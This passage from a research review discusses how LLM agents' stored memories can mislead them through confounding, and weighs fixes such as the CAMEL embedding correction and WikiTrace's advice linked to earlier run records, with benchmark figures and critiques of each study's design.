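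Some test questions don't distinguish causes from useful predictors. One asks whether a run in which the agent visited the fridge first will succeed, and "yes" is scored as the mistake. The correlation between visiting the fridge first and succeeding fell from 0.62 to 0.03 once the team accounted for the type of task, which supports that scoring. But if such runs usually succeed, "yes" is a sensible forecast whatever the reason. In a shopping question, the supposed mistake is to infer that a cheap product near the top of the results meets the customer's requirements, but in the shop example above, selection leads to the opposite inference.

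### Removing what memories share

*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a correction called CAMEL, which works on the lists of numbers that memory systems use to represent the meaning of each entry. When the agent writes an entry, CAMEL subtracts the average of the entries from the same step of the task:

$$\tilde h_m = h_m - \mu^{(s)}$$

This removes what the entries have in common, such as the room or the type of task, and keeps what is specific to each one. CAMEL also decides whether to store an entry by how much it differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the run succeeded.

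When the agent retrieves memories, CAMEL looks for directions in these numbers that vary more between steps than within a step. It treats these directions as context and ranks memories that depend on them lower.

In household tasks, CAMEL reduced the rate at which an agent using Llama 4 and the memory system G-Memory followed observed confounding from 41.9% to 22.9%. The rate fell from 57.6% to 38.3% for hidden confounding and from 34.2% to 15.8% for selection. The share of ordinary tasks solved rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. Inverse propensity weighting, which in this test gave less weight to things that frequently appeared together, lowered each of the three error rates by only two or three percentage points.

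CAMEL's causal reasoning is weaker than its results, because a feature that varies between steps can be a real cause. In the microwave example, the type of task determines the right action, yet CAMEL subtracts it. This may do little harm because the agent can read the new task in its instructions. The gain on ordinary tasks suggests that CAMEL also improves retrieval in general, so its success on the benchmark doesn't show that it can tell causes from coincidences.

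In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of false memories in the model's internal state. They keep the memory the same, change the question and measure how that state shifts. For instance, they might ask an agent with memories of driving in the United States to drive in Britain. In their tests, this often revealed problems that the answers alone did not. However, someone has to decide in advance whether a memory should still apply to the changed question, and users can't access the internal state of many commercial models.

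### Advice that links to its evidence

A memory can also let the agent check advice before following it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model traced 52% of these failures to something in memory. In one case, the memory contained a rule that a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the run that the rule came from showed otherwise.

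The WikiTrace system stores up to three pieces of advice from each run. Each piece links to an explanation of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the run's complete record. The agent starts each new task with all the stored advice. It is instructed to open the earlier run if the advice lacks a detail, comes from a failed run or contradicts other advice, or if an action fails.

Lee and colleagues compared this with the same advice without links, in eight sets of tests that included household tasks, science experiments and customer service. They also counted how often an agent with memory failed a task that it usually solved without memory:

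| Memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (new runs) |
| Advice without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Advice with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The top figure in the last column shows how much results vary by chance, since an agent without memory also fails some tasks it usually solves. Linked advice had the highest score in all eight sets, and again in three sets with a different model. It cost 17% more per task than advice without links.

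The links may not explain all of the improvement. Only the agent with links received instructions to question the advice, and in three of the five benchmarks it did better even in runs where it never opened an earlier record. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer pieces of advice in those runs, so the instructions alone may have made it more selective. Testing a version with the instructions but no records would separate the two effects.

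Access to the records seems to help most when something has gone wrong. The agent's lead over the version without links was 10.4 points when it opened a record after a problem and 3.7 points when it opened one with nothing wrong. The agent chose when to look, so this difference also reflects the kinds of tasks on which it did. Links also helped when the agent had only lessons from failed runs, which can wrongly attribute bad luck to a sound action. On tasks the agent usually solved, links then reduced the failure rate from 9.3% to 7.1% in a crafting game and from 9.4% to 8.9% in science experiments.

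*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a related system that records the reasons each stored verdict depends on, so an agent can check whether they still hold. In the paper's main test, the system was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. It works only to the extent that the agent recorded its reasons.

A link lets an agent check a piece of advice but doesn't guarantee that the advice is right. The runs in WikiTrace's tests had correct success labels, and the memory stayed fixed while the agent worked on new tasks. If an agent graded its own runs, a link might lead it to an error message it had overlooked when grading, or to a wrong answer it had marked as a success. Lee and colleagues did not test whether an agent would believe the evidence in the run or the success label.
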